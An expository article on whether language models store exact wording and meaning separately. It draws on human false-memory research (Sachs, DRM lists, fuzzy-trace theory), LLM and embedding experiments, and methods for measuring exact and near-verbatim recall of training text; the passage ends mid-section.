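# Verbatim and gist storage in language models and the faithfulness of recall

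## Exact wording, meaning, and how a language model stores text

Verbatim memory is memory for the exact words of a text, and gist memory is memory for what the text meant. Psychologists drew the distinction to describe people, who usually forget the wording of something they have read well before they forget its meaning. People now ask whether it also applies to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models can recite some passages of their training text word for word, and can answer questions about other passages that they cannot recite. They also produce quotations that sound right but contain a wrong name, date or number. Perhaps a model, like a person, stores wording and meaning separately and can retain one without the other.

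A famous sentence shows the ways a quotation can go wrong. On 8 December 1941 Franklin Roosevelt, after greeting his audience, began his *Address of the President to the Congress of the United States* (1941) with the words "Yesterday, December 7, 1941—a date which will live in infamy". Here are three imperfect versions:

- Roosevelt told Congress that the world would always remember the previous day, 7 December 1941, as a disgrace.
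- "Yesterday, December 8, 1941—a date which will live in infamy," said Franklin Roosevelt.
- "Yesterday, December 7, 1941—a date which will live in infamy," said Winston Churchill.

The paraphrase is faithful to fact but isn't meant to reproduce the wording. The version with December 8 is a near-quote, which is output presented as a quotation that keeps the original's style and most of its wording but changes some of it. The changed date makes it unfaithful to fact. The Churchill version has every word right but names the wrong speaker, so it is unfaithful to source. A reader with the text of the speech would notice the wrong date at once, but would notice the wrong speaker only if they knew who gave the speech.

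An exact copy preserves the facts as the text gives them, including the date, but a nearly exact copy may not. Roosevelt's full sentence has 31 words, and a copy with the wrong day matches 30 of them. His typed draft had "a date which will live in world history", according to DocsTeach's *President Franklin D. Roosevelt's Day of Infamy Speech*. Someone who quoted the draft's phrase today would also get a word or two wrong, but wouldn't mislead anyone about the attack. The two errors differ because the day of the month is in a content slot, a place in a sentence for a specific name, date, number or title, which the surrounding words do little to predict.

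John Adams wrote to his wife on 3 July 1776 that "The Second Day of July 1776", when Congress had voted for independence, would be the most memorable in American history. In 1805 the Boston Gazette printed the passage with "Fourth day" instead, and changed the letter's date to 5 July to match. The editorial note to *John Adams to Abigail Adams, 3 July 1776* traces the altered version through decades of newspapers and holiday speeches. In 1819 the Columbian Centinel of Boston published correct texts that Adams had supplied, but in 1826 it quoted him in support of celebrating the Fourth. If a language model were trained on American newspapers of the period, the wrong date would appear often in its training text, and a model that wrote "Fourth" might be copying that text perfectly. A test of a model's memory therefore has to compare the output with the training text, which may differ from what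 the author wrote.

### Tokens, probabilities and weights

In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model assigns a probability of .44 to "all", .33 to "the", .15 to "your" and .08 to "that". To write a text, a program runs the model to get a list of probabilities like this one, picks a token from it by a simple rule, adds the token to the text and runs the model again.

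Most common English words are single tokens, but dates are often split into several. Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao (2025), in *Date Fragments*, give the example of 20250312, which a common method of cutting text into tokens splits into 202, 503 and 12, so that neither the year nor the month stays whole. They found that heavy splitting went with accuracy drops of up to 10 points on uncommon dates, such as historical and future ones. *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that splitting tracked errors in date arithmetic very closely in Hausa (a correlation of −0.97) but only weakly in English (−0.17). Both studies tested reasoning about dates, not recall of them, but they give little reason to think that split dates are the main problem with English quotations. Splitting would also not explain the Churchill example.

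Training resembles a guessing game that the mathematician Claude Shannon described around 1950, in which one player guesses a hidden text piece by piece and the other gives the right answer after each miss. In training, the model assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens of a real text. The training program then slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its output, so that the token that actually comes next would get a higher probability next time. The penalty for each guess is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. In bits (logarithms to base 2), the penalty in the example above is 1.2 if the text continues with "all" and 2.7 if it continues with "your".

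This procedure treats a fact and a turn of phrase the same way. The date in Roosevelt's sentence and the word "infamy" are both tokens to predict, though they differ in difficulty. Shannon's players needed the most help where many continuations were possible, and after "Yesterday, December" there are 31 possible days. Someone who knows nothing about the event faces about 5 bits of uncertainty there, and knowing English well does not reduce it.

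Training produces a model's weights. These are separate from the training text, so developers can release one without the other. The makers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, while a fully open release, such as the one *Olmo 3* (2025) describes, also includes the training data. Someone who downloads only the weights cannot look up a page of the training text in them.

A model would not have room to store all the pages anyway. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained small models on random sequences of tokens. Random sequences have no grammar or subject matter to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting them by memorizing them. The amount the models memorized grew with the size of the dataset, then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter (the parameters are roughly the weights). *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*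 (2026) puts the range of such estimates at 2 to 4 bits, with the low figure from work on synthetic facts. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on more than 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold about 1.5 trillion bits, or a tenth of a bit per training token. Even the easily guessed word "all" required another 1.2 bits. This extrapolates a long way from small models, but the gap is wide enough that an error of a factor of two would not close it.

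A large model can store some passages in full, but not most. Morris and colleagues found that models trained on real text memorized the specifics of their samples until they reached capacity. When the data exceeded that capacity, the models memorized individual samples less and began to learn patterns that apply across many texts.

Courts have disagreed about whether a model's weights contain the works they were trained on. In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, over nine song lyrics that ChatGPT had reproduced on simple requests, sometimes exactly and sometimes with slight changes. The first-instance ruling held that the lyrics were reproducibly contained in the model and that this was enough to make a copy, according to Meese (2025) in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI for unauthorised reproduction*. The court dismissed only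 the claim about crediting altered lyrics to their real authors. Days earlier the UK High Court had held that an image generator's weights do not contain or reproduce copyrighted works, as The Decoder reported in *German court deepens the split on AI and copyright*. In a later case against the music generator Suno, the Munich court compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, according to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026).

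The comparison with an MP3 seems fair for storage, since a short prompt can get a model to reproduce a lyric that nobody could find by searching its weights. It is less useful for understanding errors, because engineers designed MP3 encoders to discard what listeners would not miss, but nobody chose which details of a text a language model would lose.

### Decoding, parametric memory and context

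The rule for picking each token matters when studying recall. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt gives the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, usually after a "temperature" setting has sharpened or flattened them. In an example from *Large Language Models*, another chapter of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, a temperature of 0.5 raises the probability of "all" from .44 to .59.

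Suppose a model reciting Roosevelt's Pearl Harbor speech has reached "December" and gives "7" a probability of .6 and "8" a probability of .3. Greedy decoding will produce the right date every time, while plain sampling will produce December 8 in about three runs out of ten. One wrong date is therefore weak evidence that the right one is missing from the weights. The model then predicts the rest of the text using whichever date it produced, and the basic generation loop has no step for correcting it.

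All of this concerns parametric memory, which is what a model can produce from its trained weights without the source text in its context. The context is the text the model receives when it is used: the user's prompt, any accompanying documents, and the model's own output so far. It can be hundreds of thousands of tokens long. A prompt changes the context and the network's activity but not its weights, and as Jurafsky and Martin point out, the model loses whatever it learned from the prompt when the conversation ends.

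A model with Roosevelt's speech in its context can refer back to the sentence at every step and copy the date from it, which researchers call the open-book condition. In the closed-book condition, the speech is not in the context, and the model must rely on what its weights retain from training because it cannot consult the training data. A chatbot that searches the web before answering is open-book for the pages it fetches, so a flawless quotation from it is evidence of memory only if we know the text was absent from its context.

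### Two hypotheses

One hypothesis is that a language model stores wording and meaning separately, with one part of the network, or one mechanism in it, carrying the word sequences of particular passages and another carrying what the passages were about. Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna make this kind of claim about human memory in fuzzy-trace theory. A similar idea appears in research on language models. In *FictionalQA*, Kirchenbauer, Mongkolsupawan and colleagues (2025) built a set of documents about invented events to study what they call the dual processes of fact memorization and verbatim memorization.

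The definitions from Kirchenbauer and colleagues fit two of the Roosevelt versions rather well. Factual memorization means reproducing the same content in completely different words, as the paraphrase does. Stylistic memorization means producing a similar surface with different content, and the December 8 version is close to this. Their definitions do not cover the Churchill version. Kirchenbauer and colleagues report that the conditions that produce verbatim memorization may differ from those that favour factual memorization. They expect the reason to lie in how overfitting and generalization arise in machine learning, but both can happen in the same weights, so two learning processes need not produce two separate stores.

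The rival hypothesis has a single predictor that holds some tokens of a passage more firmly than others. There is one set of weights and one training objective, and "gist" is a name for what the model can still get right when its grip on the exact sequence is loose. Morris and colleagues supply a way to put numbers on this. They compare the trained model with a reference model that has a good general knowledge of the language, and count only the bits that the trained model saves beyond it:

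memorization of *x* = log₂ *p*(*x* | trained model) − log₂ *p*(*x* | reference model)

Memorization counts as zero where the reference model does better. A passage's log probability is the sum of its tokens' log probabilities, so the saving in bits can be spread very unevenly across a sentence. Predicting "America" after "the United States of" takes almost no memory of Roosevelt's speech, since any competent model will supply the word. But if the reference model treats all 31 days as equally likely and the trained model gives the "7" in "December 7" a probability of .6, the trained model is holding about 4.2 bits for that single token.

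*From Gist to Verbatim* (2026) examined how an image generator memorizes a picture. Its results suggest that gist-like and verbatim recall can emerge at different stages of one process. According to the paper, what is worth storing first depends on what the generator can already reconstruct. Text may not behave the same way, but the result shows that both kinds of recall are possible without a separate memory for each.

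Either hypothesis can explain the December 8 quotation. With separate stores, the store for wording might keep the frame of the sentence but lose the day, and the store for meaning would then fill the gap with a date from the same events. With a single predictor, the frame is easy to predict because general English and heavy repetition both support it, while the date depends on a little information that the rest of the sentence doesn't supply. Because the output is the same in both cases, collecting more near-quotes will not settle which account is right.

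Showing that a model loses wording before facts also doesn't prove that it stores them separately. Suppose a model samples a 50-token passage and gives each correct token a probability of .99. It will recite the whole passage about 60% of the time. If every probability falls to .95, it will do so about 8% of the time, while its chance of stating a one-token fact falls only from .99 to .95. A single predictor that got slightly worse at everything would look as if it had lost its verbatim memory and kept the gist. It would be much less likely to show selective damage in both directions, where one intervention stops the model reciting a passage but spares the facts in it, and another removes the facts but spares the recitation.

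## How people remember wording and meaning, and the same tests on language models

Psychologists have the same problem with people. They cannot directly observe how many stores a person's memory has, so they have to infer what the person has kept from their mistakes on tests.

In a experiment Jacqueline Sachs reported in 1967, 96 people listened to 24 taped passages. After each passage they heard a test sentence and judged whether it was identical to a sentence from the passage or changed. Some changes altered the meaning, while others altered only the form, such as turning an active sentence into a passive one. When the test came straight after the original sentence, people noticed both kinds of change. After another 80 syllables, which take well under a minute to hear, they still did well on changes of meaning but detected changes of form at close to chance level.

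One passage was about telescopes. It contained the sentence "He sent a letter about it to Galileo, the great Italian scientist", according to Langston, in *Cognitive Psychology, Notes 12*. Eighty syllables later, people accepted a version with Galileo's name ahead of the letter about as often as they accepted the original. (A version in which Galileo sent the letter would have changed the meaning.)

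Sachs's listeners heard each sentence once and had no chance to rehearse it. She concluded that people keep the form of a sentence only until they have understood it, and then store the meaning. This does not hold for memory in general, since people can recite prayers and anthems decades after learning them.

John Bransford and Jeffery Franks (1971) got people to recognize sentences they had never heard. Participants heard short sentences that each expressed part of a larger idea. In an invented example, "The clerk burned the letter", "The letter was old" and "The letter was on the desk" add up to "The clerk burned the old letter on the desk". At the test, people were most confident about sentences that expressed a whole idea, although they had heard no sentence that did. Their confidence fell as a test sentence left out more of the idea, according to the original abstract, as reproduced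 by Psychology Software Tools. Someone who offered such a composite as a quotation would get every fact right but quote a sentence that nobody had said.

### The missing word

The experiment that researchers have most often borrowed for language models uses lists of words. James Deese devised it in 1959, but few people took notice until Roediger and McDermott revived it in *Creating False Memories* (1995). Psychologists call it the DRM paradigm, after the three researchers. Each list consists of words that people associate with one absent word, called the critical lure. A list might include "bed", "rest" and "awake", but not "sleep".

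In Roediger and McDermott's first experiment, 36 students heard six lists of 12 words, at about one word every second and a half. After each list they wrote down the words they remembered, and were told not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard. They also wrote down the critical lure for 40% of the lists, about as often as they recalled words from the middle of a list. Other unheard words appeared for only 14% of the lists, so the students weren't guessing wildly. The lure tended to come late, at about the seventh of the eight or nine words they wrote.

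The students then saw old and new words and rated how sure they were that they had heard each one. They accepted 86% of the words they had heard and 84% of the critical lures, but only 21% of weakly related new words and 2% of unrelated ones. They were sure they had heard the lure 58% of the time. In a second experiment, with 24 lists of 15 words, false recall rose to 55%. The difference between recalling a lure (40% and 55%) and recognizing it (84%) will matter in comparing people with language models.

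### Fuzzy-trace theory

Brainerd and Reyna's fuzzy-trace theory explains all of these results with a few assumptions. The first is that people store verbatim and gist traces in parallel. *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults with developmental dyslexia* gives the example of someone who reads the word "doctor" and stores both a verbatim trace of how it looks and sounds and a gist trace of its meaning. The reader forms the gist trace at the same time as the verbatim trace, rather than deriving it later from the stored wording, so the gist can survive even if the verbatim trace does not.

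People also retrieve the two traces separately, and what they see at the test affects which one comes to mind. A word from the list tends to bring back its own verbatim trace, while a related new word fits the gist. People lose access to verbatim traces faster than to gist traces, so they rely more on gist as time passes. On this account, Sachs's listeners could still remember what happened to the letter but not the word order.

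Suppose a person has studied the word "sea" and the test word is "ocean", an example from *False memory for orthographically versus semantically similar words in adolescents with dyslexia*. The theory allows for four things that might happen, each with its own probability:

- Recollection rejection (*R*): "ocean" brings back the verbatim trace of "sea", and the person rejects "ocean" because it was the other word.
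- Phantom recollection (*P*): the gist is so strong that the person has a vivid but illusory memory of having seen "ocean" itself.
- Similarity judgment (*S*): the person retrieves the gist without any such vivid memory, and accepts "ocean" because it fits.
- Guessing (*b*): nothing useful comes to mind, and the person guesses that the word is old.

If the instructions are to accept only studied words, the probability of wrongly accepting "ocean" is

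accept = (1 − *R*) × [*P* + (1 − *P*) × *S* + (1 − *P*) × (1 − *S*) × *b*]

The factor (1 − *R*) is included because a person who remembers "sea" will reject "ocean" regardless of its gist. Each later process applies only if the earlier ones have failed.

A single acceptance rate is not enough to estimate four unknowns. In a method they call conjoint recognition, Brainerd and Reyna therefore give the same test under three instructions: accept only studied words, accept only new words related to them, or accept both. A person who remembers studying "sea" should reject "ocean" under the first instruction and accept it under the other two. A person with a phantom recollection of "ocean" should accept it under the first instruction and reject it under the second.

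Say *R* is 0.3, *P* is 0.2, *S* is 0.5 and *b* is 0.1. People will then accept "ocean" 45% of the time when asked for studied words, 61% when asked for related new words and 75% when asked for both. An experimenter who sees only these percentages can work backwards. The gap between 75% and 45% is *R*. The gap between 75% and 61% is (1 − *R*) × *P*, and dividing it by 0.7 gives back the 0.2. Unrelated words show how often people guess, which leaves only *S* to find. (This treats guessing as equally common under all three instructions. The full model lets it vary.)

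The estimates are reliable only if the model behind them is valid. Several recent studies have used a shorter version of the procedure, but nobody had established that it separates verbatim from gist in the way the full version does. Liu and Brainerd (2026) used factor analyses to check this in *Evaluating the validity of the simplified conjoint-recognition model*.

Phantom recollection looks like the least natural part of the theory. Retrieving gist should feel like vague familiarity, yet people often report reliving the moment they heard the lure. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* cites a rate of 58% for these "remember" judgments about lures, as high as the rate for words people had heard. The theory can accommodate this with an extra parameter, but if gist can produce both vague and vivid memories, a memory's vividness no longer shows which trace it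 came from.

### Why dissociations count as evidence

A dissociation is a case in which one kind of memory changes while another stays the same or changes in the opposite direction. It doesn't always show that the two are stored separately. A memory with a single strength, like a single predictor, could lose wording before meaning as it weakened, so Sachs's result fits one trace as well as two.

A memory error that outlasts the correct memory is harder to explain with a single memory strength. If accepting "ocean" were a weaker form of remembering "sea", the error should fade sooner. Fuzzy-trace theory predicts that under some conditions the error will fade later, because it depends on stable gist, while the correct answer depends at first on an unstable verbatim trace. *Are Children's False Memories More Persistent than their True Memories?* reports three experiments with 5- and 8-year-olds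 whose results were consistent with this prediction.

Comparing children of different ages also tests whether verbatim and gist memory are separate traces. Studies had found that false recognition increases, decreases or stays the same with age. Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, explains how two traces could produce all three results. Both kinds of memory improve as children grow, but better verbatim memory helps a child reject a new word related to the studied ones, while better gist memory makes the child more likely to accept it. In an experiment that tested children soon after study, when verbatim traces were still accessible, older children made fewer false recognitions than younger ones. In another that tested them after a delay, older children made more.

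Schooler points out that this reasoning risks being circular, because the researchers inferred which trace the children were using from the experimental conditions and then used that inference to explain the results. Conjoint recognition avoids this problem by estimating the contributions of verbatim and gist memory directly. Brainerd and Reyna used it in a study where overall false recognition did not change with age, and found that both kinds of memory had improved, as expected if their effects on false recognition cancelled out.

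People can also show the gist effect with hardly any verbatim memory. In *Creating False Memories of Words With or Without Recognition of List Items*, experimenters showed people related words for between 20 milliseconds and 2 seconds each. People falsely recognized the lure in every condition, including those in which they could not pick out the words they had seen. In *Deep distortions in faces and places*, people's acceptance rates for different types of test item were at most weakly correlated. If memory had one underlying dimension, those rates should have risen and fallen together.

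### Objections to two traces

None of this rules out simpler accounts of the DRM effect. Memory might contain a separate trace of each of the 12 words on a list and no gist trace, and a test word might feel familiar in proportion to its total similarity to all the traces. If "bed" was on the list, it has a similarity of 1 to its own trace and perhaps 0.2 to each of the other 11, for a total of 3.2. "Sleep" was not on the list, but if its similarity to each of the 12 words is 0.3, its total is 3.6, so it would feel more familiar than "bed". These numbers are invented, but in general, adding up similarity to many separate traces can produce the same effect as a gist trace.

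Kimball (2007) treats fuzzy-trace theory as one of two leading explanations of the DRM effect. The other is activation–monitoring theory, in which hearing "bed" and "rest" makes people think of "sleep", and they later mistake having thought of the word for having heard it. Deese's original results fit this theory well. He measured how readily the words on each list made a separate group of people think of the absent word, and found a correlation of 0.87 with how often the absent word was falsely recalled. His list for "needle" included "thread", "haystack" and "injection", which all bring needles to mind but hardly share a gist.

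Another rival theory keeps most of the processes but doesn't commit to two traces. *Towards a unified theory of false memory for similar episodes* combines false recollection, false familiarity and recollection rejection in one model of how confident people are in their answers. Evidence that these processes exist is therefore not yet evidence that verbatim and gist traces produce them.

Schooler notes that psychology has many distinctions of this kind and that hardly anyone has worked out how they correspond to each other. Fuzzy-trace theory links verbatim traces to vivid recollection and gist to a feeling of familiarity. George Mandler had earlier proposed a perceptual code and a conceptual code, which sound much like verbatim and gist, but he linked the perceptual code to familiarity and the conceptual code to recollection. Since psychologists have disagreed about which kind of human memory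 is the vivid one, it would be unwise to assume that "verbatim" and "gist" already have clear meanings for a neural network.

Schooler's main objection concerns misinformation. Suppose a witness sees a car pass a stop sign and later reads that it was a yield sign. If the witness then reports a yield sign, the report comes from a real memory of a false statement. The memories of the two signs are both detailed and have much the same gist, so the distinction between verbatim and gist does little to explain which one the witness reports. The theory predicts that misinformation will make people accept the suggested item more and the original less, but so does any theory in which the two memories coexist. Schooler concludes that someone who accepts "sleep" has a fuzzy memory, meaning an accurate but underspecified one, while the misled witness has a false memory.

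The same distinction applies to quotations. If a language model had learned "Fourth day" from the newspaper versions of John Adams's letter, it would be in the same position as the witness, and a theory about how memory for wording fades would not explain its error.

It is also unclear whether people who accept a lure have lost the details of the list or just failed to retrieve them. Several findings point to a failure of retrieval. In work that Roediger and McDermott describe, people recalled prose passages repeatedly after short delays, and their recall improved from one test to the next. Anything a person recalls on the second test but not the first must have been in memory during the first.

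Schooler's own research on faces supports the same reading. People who describe a face become worse at recognizing it. Schooler first thought the description created a competing false memory. But in later experiments, describing one face also impaired recognition of a different face, which a competing memory of the first face would not explain. Schooler now suspects that putting a face into words shifts people towards gist and away from details they still have in memory. He also cites a patient whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected. The patient's right hemisphere was better than the left at rejecting new items that resembled old ones, so an error by the left hemisphere would not show that the whole brain had lost the details.

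This evidence is indirect, and some of it concerns faces or a single patient. It still suggests caution in interpreting tests on language models, where a failure to recite a passage after one prompt may likewise be due more to the prompt than to what the weights store.

### Giving the word lists to language models

In *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025) gave DRM lists to six open-weight chat models from 2024, a smaller and a larger one from each of three families. The first message contained 12 word lists. The researchers then asked about 168 words one at a time, and the model answered with one letter if the word was on the lists and another if it wasn't. They repeated the test with 30 variations of the prompt.

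Among the larger models, Gemma 2 27B and Qwen2 72B rejected every critical lure, and Llama 3.1 70B rejected 98.9%. Among the smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B accepted about 7% and Gemma 2 9B about 20%, and both rejected every unrelated word. Qwen2 7B accepted 32% of the lures, but it also accepted 33% of the unrelated words, so its mistakes were not specific to lures. People accepted 70% of the lures in an earlier study that de Langis and colleagues used for comparison.

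*Analyzing Memory Effects in Large Language Models through the Lens of Cognitive Psychology* (Cao, Schooler and Zafarani, 2025) found a small effect in GPT-4.1, OpenAI's 2025 model. The model accepted 11.4% of critical lures and 5.3% of other unstudied words, and it recognized every studied word, even after a break for arithmetic. Cao and colleagues call this consistent with the human effect. The direction is the same, but the rate is far below the 84% for Roediger and McDermott's students, and the experiment's eight lists supplied only eight critical lures. Two smaller open-weight models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, accepted no critical lures, so across the two studies smaller models were not consistently more likely to accept them.

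In both studies the list stayed in the model's context throughout, so the results don't show that language models have better verbatim memories than people. When asked about "sleep", the model could compare the word with every word on the list, as a person could with a printed copy. De Langis and colleagues found that all six models could repeat 50 random digits from context almost perfectly, while the average person manages seven. The procedure didn't require the model to have stored the list in its weights, and the results would have been much the same if its parametric memory had held only gist.

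Testing models on the published lists is also difficult because they may have seen the lists in training. Roediger and McDermott printed theirs in an appendix, and psychology papers and textbooks have repeated the "sleep" example for decades. A model trained on those pages may have learned that "sleep" is the related word missing from the list.

A model can still make errors when the text is in its context. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a long list of invented objects and their locations, then asked about both real and recombined pairs. Some objects and locations appeared in only one pair and others in as many as 20. As the number of appearances rose from one to 20, the model's acceptance of real pairs went from 97% to 98.8%, while its acceptance of recombined pairs rose from 16.9% to 52.5%. This increase in false acceptances is a form of interference. It resembles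 a wrong date in a quotation more closely than the DRM lure does, because the error puts a real detail in the wrong place.

### False memory in embedding systems

Text-embedding systems behave more like people on this test. They convert a word or passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. Search tools use these vectors to find relevant documents that share few words with a question. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

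Ray Barman, Starenky and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Forgetting*, converted all 24 published DRM lists into vectors and counted a test word as "remembered" if its similarity passed a threshold. They set the threshold so that no unrelated word passed. The critical lure passed for 14 of the 24 lists, a rate of 0.583. They compare this with a human rate of about 0.55 and stress that they tuned nothing to obtain the match.

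The match is less impressive because it compares recall in people with recognition in the embedding system. The 0.55 is the rate at which people wrote down the lure unprompted in Roediger and McDermott's second experiment. The embedding system judged words that the experimenters supplied, and on that kind of test people accept the lure 70% to 84% of the time. The system's rate also depends on the threshold for accepting a word. Requiring it to accept no unrelated words is reasonable, but a slightly looser or stricter rule would have given a different figure.

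*The Price of Meaning* (2026), a second paper by the same team, gives a mathematical reason why such systems are prone to the error. Suppose a system scores every word by the inner product of its vector with the same query vector. If the vector for "sleep" were exactly a weighted average of the vectors for the words on the list, its score would be the same weighted average of their scores. That score could not be lower than the lowest of theirs, so any threshold that accepted all the studied words would accept "sleep" too. For real words the average is only approximate, and the result holds when the approximation error is smaller than the margin by which the studied words pass.

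Ray Barman and colleagues report that all 24 lures satisfied this condition. But 10 of them did not pass in the experiment, so the guarantee cannot have applied to those lists at that threshold. It covers only thresholds that admit every studied word by a margin. The proof also does not cover systems that keep an exact record of the list and can check it.

The team then compared different kinds of memory system. A graph-based memory built on a different embedding model accepted the lure at a rate of 0.208. A keyword search never accepted it, because it matched words without regard to meaning. The language model Qwen2.5-7B never accepted it either, even though its internal vectors for the lures lay among those for the studied words. Ray Barman and colleagues attribute this to the model explicitly checking the list. The table compares the main recognition results.

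| Tested on the lists | Accepted the critical lure | Accepted unrelated or other unseen words |
|---|---|---|
| People (Roediger and McDermott, first experiment) | 84% | 2% |
| Gemma 2 9B (de Langis and colleagues) | 20% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B (same study) | 7% | 0% |
| Qwen2 7B (same study) | 32% | 33% |
| Three larger models (same study) | 0–1% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 (Cao and colleagues) | 11% | 5% |
| Embedding system (Ray Barman and colleagues) | 58% | 0%, by choice of threshold |

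The embedding result matters most for the argument about people because the system accepts lures even though it has only one vector for each word and no separate verbatim and gist traces. A high rate of false recognition therefore cannot by itself show that a person or machine has two kinds of memory trace, so the case for fuzzy-trace theory has to rest on the dissociations.

*The Price of Meaning* also includes a test that does bear on parametric memory. The team asked Qwen2.5-7B questions from PopQA, a set of 14,267 factual questions, without giving it any source text, and grouped the questions by how many others were close in meaning. Accuracy was perfect for questions with fewer than 50 near neighbours, 25.7% for those with 50 to 200, and 11.3% for those with more than 1,000. This looks like interference among similar facts in the weights. But a perfect score is surprising for a model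 of that size and may come from a small group of questions. Questions with many near neighbours may also be harder for other reasons, such as being about more obscure people.

### Predictions for a model's weights

For a proper DRM test of parametric memory, researchers would train a model on the lists and then question it without the lists in its context. More generally, they can use fuzzy-trace theory to predict what a model retains from training, provided the tests are closed-book.

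If a model's weights store wording and meaning separately, further training on other material should erode them at different rates. Losing the ability to recite a passage before losing its facts would not be enough to show separate storage. The research on children suggests a stricter test, using a related statement that never appeared in the training text. The model could come to accept this statement as part of a passage it had learned. If it still did so after it could no longer recognize the original, the result would be hard to explain with a single fading memory.

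The two kinds of memory should also have different causes. In people, repetition strengthens memory for wording, and links to related material strengthen memory for meaning. If the same holds for language models, training on one sentence a hundred times should make a model good at reciting it. Training on the same fact in a hundred different sentences should make a model good at using the fact, but little better at reciting any of those sentences. If the two memories are stored separately, it should also be possible to damage either one without damaging the other.

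The prediction about errors is the biggest problem for the theory. Someone who has kept the gist and lost the wording should make mistakes that preserve the meaning. For example, people often quote Roosevelt as saying "a day that will live in infamy". He said "a date which", but the meaning is the same. The version with December 8 has the opposite fault, since it keeps his phrasing but gets the date wrong.

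Fuzzy-trace theorists can reply that an exact number is a verbatim detail, and that a gist such as "early December 1941" fits the 8th as well as the 7th. But then the verbatim trace must have lost the number while keeping "a date which will live in infamy" word for word. Verbatim memories may well break into fragments, but the theory doesn't explain why the number would be lost first. A single predictor does explain it, because the number is the part of the sentence that is hardest to predict from the rest.

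## How exact and near-exact recall are measured

Exact recall, which most papers on the subject call extraction, is a model's word-for-word reproduction of a passage from its training data. The usual test takes 100 consecutive tokens from a training text and prompts the model with the first 50, called the prefix. The model continues by greedy decoding, and passes if its next 50 tokens (about 38 words) exactly match the other 50, called the suffix.

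The test works best on base models, which are trained only to continue text, because a chatbot given half a paragraph tends to reply to it. The test is also strict. One changed comma counts as a failure, and so does a passage the model often recites when sampling but misses under greedy decoding.

### The probability of a recitation

A finer measure is the probability that the model will produce the exact suffix. This is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it:

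*p*(suffix | prefix) = *p*(*t*₁ | prefix) × *p*(*t*₂ | prefix, *t*₁) × … × *p*(*t*₅₀ | prefix, *t*₁ … *t*₄₉)

Researchers can calculate this without generating any text, by running the model once on the whole passage and reading off the probability it gave each actual next token.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, count a passage as memorized if this probability is at least 0.1%. They assume a common form of sampling that draws only from the 40 most probable tokens at each step. The threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a suffix's tokens need an average probability (a geometric mean) of about .87 to reach it. A suffix whose tokens each have a probability of .9 has a probability of only 0.5%.

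The average can hide high uncertainty about particular facts. Suppose a suffix contains two days of the month, and the model predicts the other 48 tokens with certainty but assigns equal probability to all 31 days each time. The probability of the exact suffix is 1/31 × 1/31, or 0.104%, which is just enough for the passage to count as memorized, even though nearly every recitation would have at least one wrong date.

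### Counting near misses

*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from *The Great Gatsby*. Given a prefix from the novel, Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta, assigned the exact suffix a probability of 0.1431, so it would produce that suffix about once in every seven attempts. But the greedy continuation was a near miss, so the standard test would count the passage as not memorized.

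To count near misses, they use the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of edits that will turn one sequence into another. An edit inserts, deletes or replaces a single token. A near-verbatim match is a continuation within a set number of edits of the suffix, in this case five. The near-verbatim probability is the total probability of all such continuations:

*p*(near-verbatim) = sum of *p*(*v* | prefix) over every continuation *v* with distance(*v*, suffix) ≤ 5

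In the *Gatsby* example, the exact suffix, the greedy continuation and one other close version have a combined probability of 0.3579. Adding the other near matches the researchers found brings the total to 0.716, five times the probability of the exact text.

Checking every possible near match is impractical because, with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are more than a trillion ways to replace one or two tokens in a 50-token suffix. Random sampling is also slow, since a reliable estimate near the 0.1% threshold takes about 100,000 samples per passage. A faster method builds continuations one token at a time, keeps only the 20 most probable at each step, and then adds up the probabilities of those that are close enough to the suffix. This total may miss some near matches, so the true probability could be higher.

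They used this method on 10,000 passages from Wikipedia articles in the training data of OLMo 2 32B and found that counting near matches raised the share of extractable passages from 1.42% to 2.57%. Part of that increase arises because the search missed some exact matches; the direct calculation puts the exact share at 1.61%. The gain is still large, and the search probably missed some near matches as well.

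Exact matching can be a misleading standard. In one example, the copy of *Gatsby* in the training data has a typo, "whe Daisy" for "when Daisy". Llama 2 70B had no chance of producing the suffix with the typo, but a probability of 0.863 of producing a near match, most often one with the typo corrected. Under an exact-match test, the passage would count as not memorized, although the corrected version is closer to what Fitzgerald wrote than the training copy is. Another edition may have been in the training data, or the model may have corrected the typo from its general knowledge of spelling.

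Near-exact recall often looks like a weaker form of exact recall. Llama 2 13B could produce 208 passages of *Gatsby* only as near matches, and the larger Llama 2 70B could produce 106 of these exactly. Among the passages that all three sizes of Llama 2 could recall in some form, the median near-verbatim probability rose from 0.037 in the smallest model to 0.693 in the largest. A single predictor would produce this pattern if its accuracy depended on how well it had learned the text. The pattern doesn't rule out separate stores, since a larger model could also have a better store for wording.

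### What an edit can change

Edit distance treats all tokens alike. Here are two imperfect copies of Roosevelt's words:

- "Yesterday December 7, 1941—a date which will live in infamy"
- "Yesterday, December 7, 1942—a date which will live in infamy"

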